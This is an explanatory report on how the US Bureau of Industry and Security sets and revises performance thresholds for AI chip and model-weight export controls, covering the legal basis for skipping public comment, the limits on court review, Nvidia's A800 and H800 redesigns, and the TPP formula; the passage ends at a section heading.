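# How the US government revises performance thresholds in AI chip and model-weight export controls

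## The controls, the agency and the rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, especially to China. A chipmaker enters its chip's speed into a formula in federal regulations, and the result largely determines whether the company needs the government's permission to sell that chip abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set the first thresholds for this result in October 2022 and has repeatedly revised them or the rules around them since then. In January 2025, BIS also set a threshold for AI models themselves, which it never enforced and removed in November 2026.

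### The agency and the license

BIS administers US controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips and radars. It writes its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR include the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers containing such chips fall under 4A090. The E in 4E091, the short-lived entry for AI models, stands for technology.

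A license is the government's permission for a particular export. Under the EAR, the license requirement extends beyond shipments from the United States to "reexports" from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. The coverage of foreign-made goods is especially important for AI chips, because American companies design many of the leading ones and factories in Taiwan make them.

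The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how applications are reviewed in *Export Controls* (2025). BIS sends each application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and can end with the President. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024).

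The agency is small for this job. Its funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its positions rose from 403 to 585, but GAO found that more than half of the new ones went to a new office for the security of communications supply chains. Export Administration, the arm that drafts the export regulations and reviews license applications, grew from 217 positions to 218 over the same period.

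BIS does not always write its own rules. Other departments routinely review its drafts, and in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) the agency said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed and written its latest rule.

### How a threshold works

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value). If a chip supports several types of operation, its TPP is the highest result among them. A chip that peaks at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800.

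The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set 4,800 as one of its thresholds when it rewrote the chip controls in October 2023. A chip at or above 4,800 falls under 3A090. A second test, which takes account of the chip's area, may still cover a chip just below that threshold.

Whether the sale of an item covered by 3A090 needs a license also depends on the buyer and the destination. The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Since November 2023, it has also applied to companies from these places when they operate abroad. For example, a firm with its headquarters in Beijing and a data center in another country counts, for this purpose, as a buyer from a D:5 country. In some cases, a "license exception", a standing permission with conditions, lets the exporter ship without applying for a license.

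When the rules require a license, a separate license review policy determines how officials treat the application. Under a presumption of approval, they generally grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, officials told GAO, the applicant must provide enough justification and evidence to overcome the presumption. Under the October 2023 rule, the same chip could require a license for both China and many countries outside D:5, but applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while applications for those other countries faced a presumption of approval.

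BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the license requirement. It loosened one this way in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers chips such as Nvidia's H200. Sellers still need a license to ship these chips to China, and a TPP threshold of 4,800 helps determine which chips require one. But the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the applicant meets a list of conditions.

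BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. A presumption of denial works much like a ban, partly because it discourages companies from applying.

### Why the controls target computing power

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the first of the chip rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The agency said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous military systems, and run the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited mass surveillance of Chinese citizens.

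AI was part of that case from the start, and its share has grown. By October 2023 BIS was arguing that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons. In the November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the concern is access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models, which BIS links to weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (An executive order had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so the 2026 rule refers to "SI" chips. They are the same kind of chips.)

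Chips also suit export control for practical reasons. They are physical objects with a measurable speed, and their production depends on a small number of suppliers in a few countries. But the government cannot tell from a chip's speed how its owner will use it. The same processor can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and BIS has argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties private companies to the armed forces, makes civilian and military uses harder to distinguish. Much of the trouble with the thresholds arises because TPP is only an indirect measure of the danger that worries the government.

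Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. Because the weights are a file, they are far easier to move than a shipment of processors. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS placed a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), described these as the first export controls on model weights.

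### Rules, letters and announcements

Under the ordinary US procedure, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, which has no legal force, and invites public comment. It considers the comments and then issues a final rule, which changes the regulations. An interim final rule takes effect first, sometimes on the day it is published, and the agency then takes comments and may revise the rule. BIS may issue rules this way because ECRA exempts its export rules from the ordinary procedure.

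BIS released the first chip rule on October 7, 2022, and its parts took effect on October 7, 12 and 21. Comments were originally due on December 12, more than seven weeks after the last part took effect. BIS published its replies in October 2023, in the same rules that changed the controls. BIS can also issue a final rule without proposing it first. It did so in January 2026, and that change took effect on the day BIS published it.

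BIS can also act without amending the regulations. In an "is informed" letter, it tells one company that a specified export now needs a license. The public may learn of such a requirement only from the company. In April 2025, for example, Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government now required a license to export its H20 chip to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 chip. BIS also issues guidance to explain how it interprets rules already in force. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, which had begun two and a half years earlier, also applies outside China.

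BIS can also stop a rule by announcement. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies generally had until May 15 to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, BIS announced in the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that enforcement officials had instructions not to enforce the rule. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

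The AI Diffusion Rule was one of several export-control changes the Biden administration made in its final months. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, counted four far-reaching updates in that period. Two, issued on December 2, 2024, restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that face extra license requirements. In January 2025, a day after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published another interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which concerns the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

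| Date | Form | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Interim final rule | BIS creates 3A090 and requires a license to export the chips it covers to China |
| October 2023 | Interim final rule | BIS replaces the first formula with TPP and a test of performance per unit of chip area, and extends the license requirement to many more countries |
| December 2024 | Interim final rule, with a separate Entity List rule | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Allen and Goldston describe |
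| January 2025 | Interim final rule (AI Diffusion Rule) | BIS revises the chip controls, with license requirements worldwide, and adds model weights under 4E091 |
| January 2025 | Interim final rule | BIS sets due diligence procedures for chip factories and their customers |
| April 2025 | Letter | Nvidia now needs a license to export the H20, and any chip that matches its bandwidth, to China and other D:5 countries |
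| May 2025 | Announcement | BIS declares that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Final rule | BIS moves China applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Interim final rule | BIS requires a license for chips bound for data centers that give Chinese and other D:5 companies large amounts of remote computing power, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

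Six of these nine actions were interim final rules, and none began as a proposed rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term expansion of the controls "albeit in fits and starts". For example, BIS abandoned one rule before companies had to comply with it, and it relaxed the controls on chips well above the 2023 threshold.

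### Speed and its price

Does wide discretion let an agency keep pace with technology, and at what price?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended acting without advance warning by arguing in 2023 that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule could have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS also told GAO that companies had responded to the rules by redesigning chips to perform slightly below the threshold, so they needed no license. Proposing a threshold months ahead gives engineers a head start on the next redesign. But any published threshold gives them a target, and acting fast only shortens the time before the agency must act again. After the October 2023 rules, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) cited press reports that further updates would come at least once a year.

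GAO analyzed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments on the rules and interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer. One complaint was that interim final rules left companies no time to understand a requirement, or to warn of unintended consequences, before it became enforceable. Another was that the rules were so complex that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. Some companies stopped exporting until they had worked out what the rules meant.

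These parties have a stake in the rules, and a handful of interviews is weak evidence of how common the problems are. But BIS partly agreed with them. It knew that the 2022 rule might have unintended effects, and it relied on later comments to help find them. GAO did not assess how well the rules achieve their objectives, so it did not establish whether issuing them quickly improved security.

Whoever runs the agency can use the same freedom. One administration used it to tighten the chip controls within days. The next used it to drop a published rule by press release and then to ease sales to China without asking for comments first. A chipmaker that finds a new threshold unworkable, or a critic who finds a relaxation reckless, can object on the record only after the rule has taken effect.

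## The legal power to change a threshold without prior comment

BIS can change a chip threshold without prior comment because ECRA exempts its export rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The APA also has its own exception for "foreign affairs functions", which people often confuse with ECRA's exemption. Either one lets an agency skip prior comment, but only ECRA's also blocks the usual lawsuit against an arbitrary rule.

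### What Congress delegated

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the President the power to control exports, and the Secretary of Commerce exercises most of it through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In its January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200, BIS cited its powers to establish a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorized exports, require licenses, and take "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA" that no other law prohibits.

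Congress did not specify a performance threshold in these provisions, or a unit of measurement or method for choosing one. Under the statement of policy in section 4811 of title 50 of the US Code, officials are to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. They may use them to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to further US foreign policy. An official could defend a TPP threshold of 4,800 in those terms as easily as one half or twice as high.

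The policy statement also links national security to American leadership in technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited ECRA's language on maintaining US leadership when it tightened the chip controls in October 2023. It drew on the same idea in January 2026, when it eased restrictions on sales to China and cited the need to maintain US "technological superiority".

Congress has been more specific in the past. In a 1997 defense law, it set a threshold of 2,000 million theoretical operations per second for computer exports to certain countries. The President had to report to Congress and then wait 180 days before changing it.

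In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS acknowledged that ECRA requires its rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to have "the flexibility to be adapted". The U.S. Code also directs officials to work regularly to reduce complexity in the system. These aims conflict in practice, because companies cannot predict a threshold that BIS can adapt quickly, and Congress didn't say which should take priority.

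Section 4817 of ECRA requires a notice and comment period in the process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that need controls. BIS has issued proposed rules under this section. For the January 2026 chip rule, it relied instead on its general powers, which do not require public comment.

### ECRA's exemption and the foreign affairs exception

Section 553 of the APA requires an agency to give notice of a proposed rule and take comments, then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before putting it into effect. The agency may skip these steps for "good cause" if they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it must give its reasons in the rule. Sections 701 to 706 let people harmed by a rule sue the agency, and a court must set aside a rule it finds arbitrary or contrary to law.

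Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts actions under ECRA from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements (section 553), its rules on hearings, and its provisions for judicial review (sections 701 to 706). The two exceptions concern penalties, and BIS must still offer a hearing before it fines a company.

The list skips section 552, which includes the Freedom of Information Act and the duty to publish general rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. BIS can therefore surprise the public with a rule, but it cannot bind the public with a secret one. (An "is informed" letter avoids the problem, because the company it binds has received it.)

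Before ECRA, Congress had put the exemption in nearly the same words into the Export Administration Act of 1979 (U.S. Code, *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*). The National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, noted that the 1979 act was the only major export control statute that exempted the Commerce Department's actions from judicial review under the APA.

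But the 1979 act followed the exemption with a clause headed "Public participation". It stated Congress's intent that, as far as practicable, Commerce should issue new controls in proposed form and allow meaningful comment before they took effect. If a control had to take effect at once, Commerce was to invite comments afterwards and reissue the rule in final form after considering them. ECRA kept the exemption, but section 4821 has no such clause. Courts could hardly have enforced the old clause, since it only stated an intent, but critics of a rushed rule could cite it.

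The APA's own exception, section 553(a)(1), applies to every agency, but only "to the extent" that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. The congressional committees that wrote the APA warned against applying the exception to everything that crosses a border. They meant it for cases where public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences", and some federal appeals courts have adopted that phrase as a test. In *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980), for example, the Ninth Circuit cautioned that the exception could not cover immigration rules in general, even though they all concern foreigners.

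| | ECRA's exemption | Foreign affairs exception |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | 50 U.S.C. 4821 | 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1) |
| What it covers | Functions exercised under ECRA, apart from penalty cases | Any agency's rule, to the extent that it involves a military or foreign affairs function |
| Prior comment and the 30-day wait | Removed | Removed |
| APA lawsuit against an arbitrary rule | Removed | Still available |
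| What the agency must show | That it acted under ECRA | That the rule really involves such a function |

The confusion between the two exemptions dates from the period after the 1979 act lapsed in 2001. Presidents kept the export regulations in force under emergency powers until ECRA replaced the act in 2018, and during those years BIS routinely cited the foreign affairs exception when it skipped prior comment. Since 2018, BIS has had a broader exemption that requires less explanation.

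The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has relied on that broader exemption for the chip rules. In October 2023, it defended issuing the 2022 rule without a proposal as "consistent with BIS's statutory authority in ECRA". In January 2026, it cited only ECRA for skipping the proposal, the comments and the delay in effective date. In April 2026, it used the same provision for a rule on a deadline for chip designers.

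In November 2025, after a trade truce with China, BIS suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to companies owned by listed Chinese firms. Although the suspension was plainly part of diplomacy, the agency again cited ECRA as its authority to act without prior comment (BIS, 2025).

The phrase "foreign affairs function" appears in BIS rules for other purposes. In *Controls on Exports and Reexports of Water Cannon Systems* (2020), BIS cited a "military and foreign affairs function" to claim exemption from an executive order on cutting regulation, and cited ECRA to claim exemption from the APA. The two claims are within a few lines of each other, so a reader skimming the page could easily mistake them for one.

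In March 2025, the State Department tried to widen the foreign affairs exception for the whole government. In *Foreign Affairs Functions* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all efforts by any federal agency to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function under the APA. The notice, about a page long, mentions export control enforcement but mostly concerns border security and immigration.

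Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025) noted that agencies had already been claiming the exception more often. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *"Foreign Affairs" Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025) identified customs and trade rules as the area Rubio's determination could affect, and warned that they might change overnight. The determination is hard to reconcile with the committees' warning in the 1940s, and a court need not accept it. It changes very little for chip thresholds, because BIS already had a stronger exemption.

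ECRA's exemption also frees the Bureau of Industry and Security from the duty to analyze how a rule will affect small businesses. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires that analysis only when the law requires an agency to propose the rule first. The bureau stated in January 2026 that it had therefore prepared no such analysis.

### How BIS makes an interim final rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts the rules. ECRA requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and others as appropriate. The drafters can also consult BIS's technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. BIS says it consulted these committees on the October 2022 rule and worked with them "extensively" afterwards to revise the limits in 3A090. Some people in the industry could therefore give BIS their views before the public could, although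 BIS did not say how much of the 2022 draft they saw.

The draft then goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules under Executive Order 12866 and circulates them to other departments. The order exempts most rules that concern foreign affairs, but it expressly covers rules on the import and export of non-defense goods. So even when BIS skips public comment, it may still have to satisfy the rest of the executive branch. OIRA treated the January 2026 rule as significant.

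This stage gives outsiders their only regular hint that a rule is coming. *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, June 2026) reported that OIRA had received an interim final rule from BIS on critical technologies controls. The government's published agenda of planned rules also had an entry that mentioned controls on emerging and foundational technologies. A chipmaker can see from a title and a short summary that it has reason to worry, but not where the threshold will be. ECRA also requires the President to notify two congressional committees before the regulations change.

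The Office of the Federal Register then posts the finished document for public inspection a few days before printing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access to data centers on November 15, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it was published and took effect on November 19. BIS left the effective date blank in the inspection copy for the Federal Register to fill in with the publication date.

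A rule can take effect before the Federal Register publishes it. The first parts of the October 2022 rule applied from October 7, but the rule was not published until October 13. The April 2026 rule took effect on April 7, two days before its scheduled publication. The Federal Register Act makes this possible by treating a document as notice to everyone once it is on public inspection.

BIS can also choose to delay when a rule takes effect. In October 2023, it gave most of its new provisions what it called a 30-day delay, the same period the APA would have required. It counted from the day it released the text, so companies had 23 days from publication on October 25.

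BIS issued the November 2026 rule before taking comments on it. The comment period lasts 60 days, until January 19, 2027. Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a license. If their comments persuade BIS that it set the threshold in the wrong place, the agency will have about four weeks after the comment period closes to correct it before those data centers need their licenses.

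The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no legal duty to respond to comments on its export control rules. Under the ordinary procedure, an agency has to answer significant comments because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignores them. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) removes both that duty and that court review. In practice BIS does reply, sometimes at length. It counted 43 responsive comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, but it answered them a year after the rule took effect, in new interim final rules that opened another round of comments.

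### What a court can still review

Under the APA, a chipmaker that believed a BIS threshold covered harmless products could ask a court to review whether the agency had considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. The court could send the rule back to the agency but would not choose a new threshold itself.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, won a case of this kind in 2021 under a different law, which did not exclude APA review. The Defense Department had put the company on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", which barred Americans from investing in it. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*, a federal judge found the department's explanation inadequate and its evidence weak, and suspended the listing. The department then removed Xiaomi from the list.

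Companies on BIS's Entity List have a much harder time challenging BIS in court, as *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022) showed. BIS had listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, in 2020 over alleged forced labor. The company denied the allegation and sued. Since it could not use the APA, it argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses and that BIS had therefore acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal power).

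The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. To win such a claim, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. Changji Esquel could not identify such a prohibition, and ECRA's policy statement names protecting human rights as one aim of export controls. The Supreme Court confirmed how narrow this route is in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a case unrelated to exports, and compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

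That test is especially hard to meet in a challenge to a threshold. A chipmaker would need a provision of ECRA that forbids the number BIS chose, and Congress wrote no provision about numbers. The breadth of the delegation and the loss of APA review together make a threshold harder to challenge than either would alone. A challenger would do better against an action that ECRA specifically forbids, such as charging a fee for considering a license application.

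The bar on judicial review also applies in criminal cases. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), defendants accused of exporting goods without a license wanted to dispute Commerce's reasons for putting those goods on the control list. The Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review that decision. Two years later, in *United States v. Bozarov*, a defendant accused of illegal exports to Bulgaria argued that Congress could not constitutionally delegate so much power while barring judicial review. The same court disagreed, partly because judges could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Secretary had exceeded the powers Congress delegated. Both cases arose under the 1979 act, but ECRA's exemption is almost identical.

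Courts are more likely to hear constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak very clearly before it will read a statute as barring them, and ECRA contains no such language. But due process mostly protects people against decisions about them in particular. It gives a company no right to a hearing before an agency issues a general rule, and a foreign company with no presence or property in the United States may have no due process rights.

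Free speech offers another way to challenge export controls, at least for software. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over export rules that required a license to publish encryption code. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the rules violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. A developer could try a similar argument against a control on model weights, but it would be harder to make because nobody reads billions of weights the way programmers read source code to understand how a program works.

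BIS evidently expects some lawsuits to proceed. On the same day as the water cannon rule, it published a separate rule on how it would give classified evidence to a court reviewing its actions. The judge sees this evidence in private and the other side does not see it, so a company with a valid claim may still have to argue against reasons it cannot read.

These limits apply to a company that wants a control removed. Someone who thinks BIS has loosened a control too far must meet the same test and must first show a concrete injury of their own, which a general risk to national security is unlikely to count as.

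### Stockpiling, secrecy and the 1973 recommendation

The main argument for the exemption, which BIS made in 2023, is that advance notice gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Chips last for years, so those ordered before a deadline weaken the control long after it.

Another argument for skipping prior comment is diplomatic. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described as presenting a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. If BIS had published that list as a proposal, it would have publicly accused five governments before deciding whether to act, and given each of them months to lobby against it. Smugglers in those countries would also have had those months to move chips.

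Both arguments are sound for some rules, but they do not justify exempting all of them. The APA already lets an agency act at once for good cause, and a real danger of stockpiling ought to qualify. ECRA lets the agency do so without having to give a reason and defend it.

The January 2026 rule loosened a control, so buyers had no reason to stockpile chips before it took effect. In explaining why it took no comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed no emergency and cited only ECRA. Under the APA, an agency can skip the 30-day wait for a rule that relieves a restriction, but it must still propose the rule and take comments unless another exception applies. BIS might have argued that a delay would cost American companies sales or complicate talks with China, but because it relied on ECRA, it did not have to.

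The history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suggests that it can often seek comment before changing a threshold. In 2022, commenters complained that BIS had abandoned a long-standing practice of seeking input first. BIS replied that it had followed this practice mainly during a reform in which Commerce took over items from the State Department's arms export rules. Those items were already controlled, so there was no rush, and before that reform BIS had issued the vast majority of its rules without proposing them first. That account of the history is fair, but it also implies that BIS can propose a rule first when existing controls will remain in force in the meantime. By 2026, that was true of many changes to the chip thresholds.

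BIS said it was delaying the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date so that companies could study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply. But according to Hogan Lovells, the comment period ended and general compliance began on the same date, May 15, 2025, which left BIS no time to change the rule in response to comments before companies had to comply.

The best defense of a blanket exemption is that relying on the good-cause exception instead would also cause delays. Courts read that exception narrowly, and the agency might need classified intelligence to justify using it. A judge could also suspend a control during the dispute, and chips shipped in those weeks would not be recovered. That risk is serious for a new restriction on China but close to zero for a relaxation, so whether it justifies the exemption depends on the rule.

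In December 1973, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended that Congress abolish the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions. It reasoned that many of these rules affect the public as much as other rules do, and that agencies have as much to learn from comments on them. It proposed a narrower exception for matters that an executive order required to be kept secret. To skip comment on the other rules, agencies would have had to rely on the good cause exception. The Conference also urged agencies to take comments voluntarily wherever they could until Congress acted.

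Congress never adopted the recommendation. Even if it did now, BIS could still issue chip thresholds without prior comment, because its exemption comes from ECRA. To require prior comment, Congress would have to amend section 4821 or add the requirement elsewhere in ECRA, as it did for emerging and foundational technologies.

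## The 2022 chip threshold and its 2023 rewrite

BIS first set a threshold for AI chips in October 2022, slightly below the performance of Nvidia's A100, which many companies then used to train AI models. Nvidia responded with a version for China that was just as fast at AI calculations but fell outside the control. BIS rewrote the threshold a year later to cover that version, and Nvidia designed another set of chips just below the new limits.

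### The October 2022 test

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security placed a chip under 3A090 only if it met two conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and all of its connections. Traffic between the chip and its working memory did not count.

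The first condition uses the quantity that BIS later named TPP. Multiplying by the bit length allows comparison between chips that work with long and short numbers, since many AI chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

BIS based a chip's score on its theoretical maximum speed, with every part of the chip working at once, so nobody had to run the chip to find the score. It assumed that this maximum was the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. It counted only "dense" calculations. Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and their makers often advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which can be twice the dense speed.

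Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 percent above the threshold. Its NVLink connections, which join Nvidia chips inside a server, carry 600 GB/s, the lowest rate the control covered. The newer H100 exceeds both thresholds. It performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824, and its NVLink connections carry 900 GB/s.

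The second condition had a technical rationale. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging partial results, so a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. But the control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that missed either one.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia chose to stay below the second threshold, the one for transfer rate. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was selling the A800 to customers in China in place of the A100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* put the A800's transfer rate at 400 GB/s. The A800 kept the A100's computing speed and therefore its score of 4,992.

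In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100. The resulting H800 kept the H100's score of 15,824, more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia cut the NVLink rate from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. It also cut the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which is needed for scientific simulations but mostly not for AI training.

BIS had anticipated that a chipmaker might limit a chip's connections in software and let the buyer remove the limit, so the 2022 text covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. In a statement to Reuters, carried by Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". The A800 still fell under a lower entry on the control list, 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s, but that entry by itself requires a license only for a few destinations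 such as Iran and North Korea. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment.

How much the A800 slowed training depended on how much time the chips spent exchanging data. Suppose that A100s spend 10 percent of a training job exchanging data over NVLink and cannot calculate during that time. At the A800's 400 GB/s instead of 600, the exchanges would take 50 percent longer, and the whole job would take 5 percent longer. Under the same assumption, the H800's larger bandwidth cut would make the job 12.5 percent longer. Engineers can often avoid part of this delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. The cut also did not affect the network between servers, which runs over separate hardware.

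Nvidia evidently expected buyers to accept the difference. According to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022), the company had said its alternatives should "fulfill most of the needs in China", which accounted for 26 percent of its revenue in its 2022 financial year. Fortune (2023) described the China versions as the two flagship chips with "a clever tweak" and a new label.

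In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had studied press reports, public comments and intelligence since the 2022 rule, and had learned that some chips the rule did not control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Removing the transfer rate

The October 2023 rule therefore dropped the 600 GB/s condition. In the accompanying press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS attributed the change to public comments, recent technical developments and its analysis of how the first rule had worked. At a public briefing on November 6, BIS said it had found that the transfer rate was not the best way to gauge a chip's capacity for AI, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. Clarifies and Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023).

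With that condition gone, a score of 4,800 was enough to bring any data center chip under the control, and this change alone caught the A800 and the H800. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*, citing administration officials, instead credited the new performance density test. Both chips also exceed the density threshold, but the control would have covered them without that test.

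A commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate the transfer rate, and BIS replied in the rule's preamble that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. The revised entry contains no such parameter. The reply has no legal effect because the entry's text binds exporters, but a company that read only the replies would have misunderstood the test.

BIS remained interested in connections between chips and asked for comments on a way to exempt some powerful chips if their hardware prevented them from working in very large groups. In its example, a group of up to 256 AI chips in one product could communicate freely with one another, but their communication with anything outside the group would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The chips might identify one another through cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamperproof silicon. Such a group could train small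 and medium models but would be of little use in a cluster for training the largest ones.

Unlike the 2022 condition, that proposal would have come close to capping the size of a cluster, because it limited data moving in or out of a group of chips to 1 GB/s. A limit of 400 GB/s per chip slightly slows a cluster of any size. But the proposal depended on hardware that BIS was still asking companies to suggest.

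### The formula for total processing performance

BIS kept the figure of 4,800 but changed how companies calculate it. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation". Its technical notes counted whole-number and decimal arithmetic along with "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, and one commenter pointed out that this could include almost any kind of data processing. Others asked for a formula. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practical guide with one of its technical advisory committees but decided a simpler definition would be better.

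The 2023 definition counts only the calculation that dominates AI work, the multiply-accumulate. The chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, or D = A × B + C. BIS calls the peak rate of these, in trillions per second, MacTOPS. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

If a chip has several processing units, the company adds up their results. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count one multiply-accumulate as two operations on their data sheets. An A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before.

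The 2023 definition also settled the meaning of "bit length" by counting only the inputs to the multiplication. In 2022 it was the length of the longest input or output of the operation. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits for accuracy, so a literal reader could have used 32 and given the A100 a score of 9,984, although BIS's worked example pointed to 16.

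The simplification removed the branch for analog chips, which calculate with continuous signals. That branch was one of four in the 2022 entry, whose notes also mentioned artificial neurons and units that use light. The 2023 entry covers chips with "digital processing units". The omission was minor in 2023, when nearly every chip that companies used to train large models was digital.

### Performance density and the two tiers

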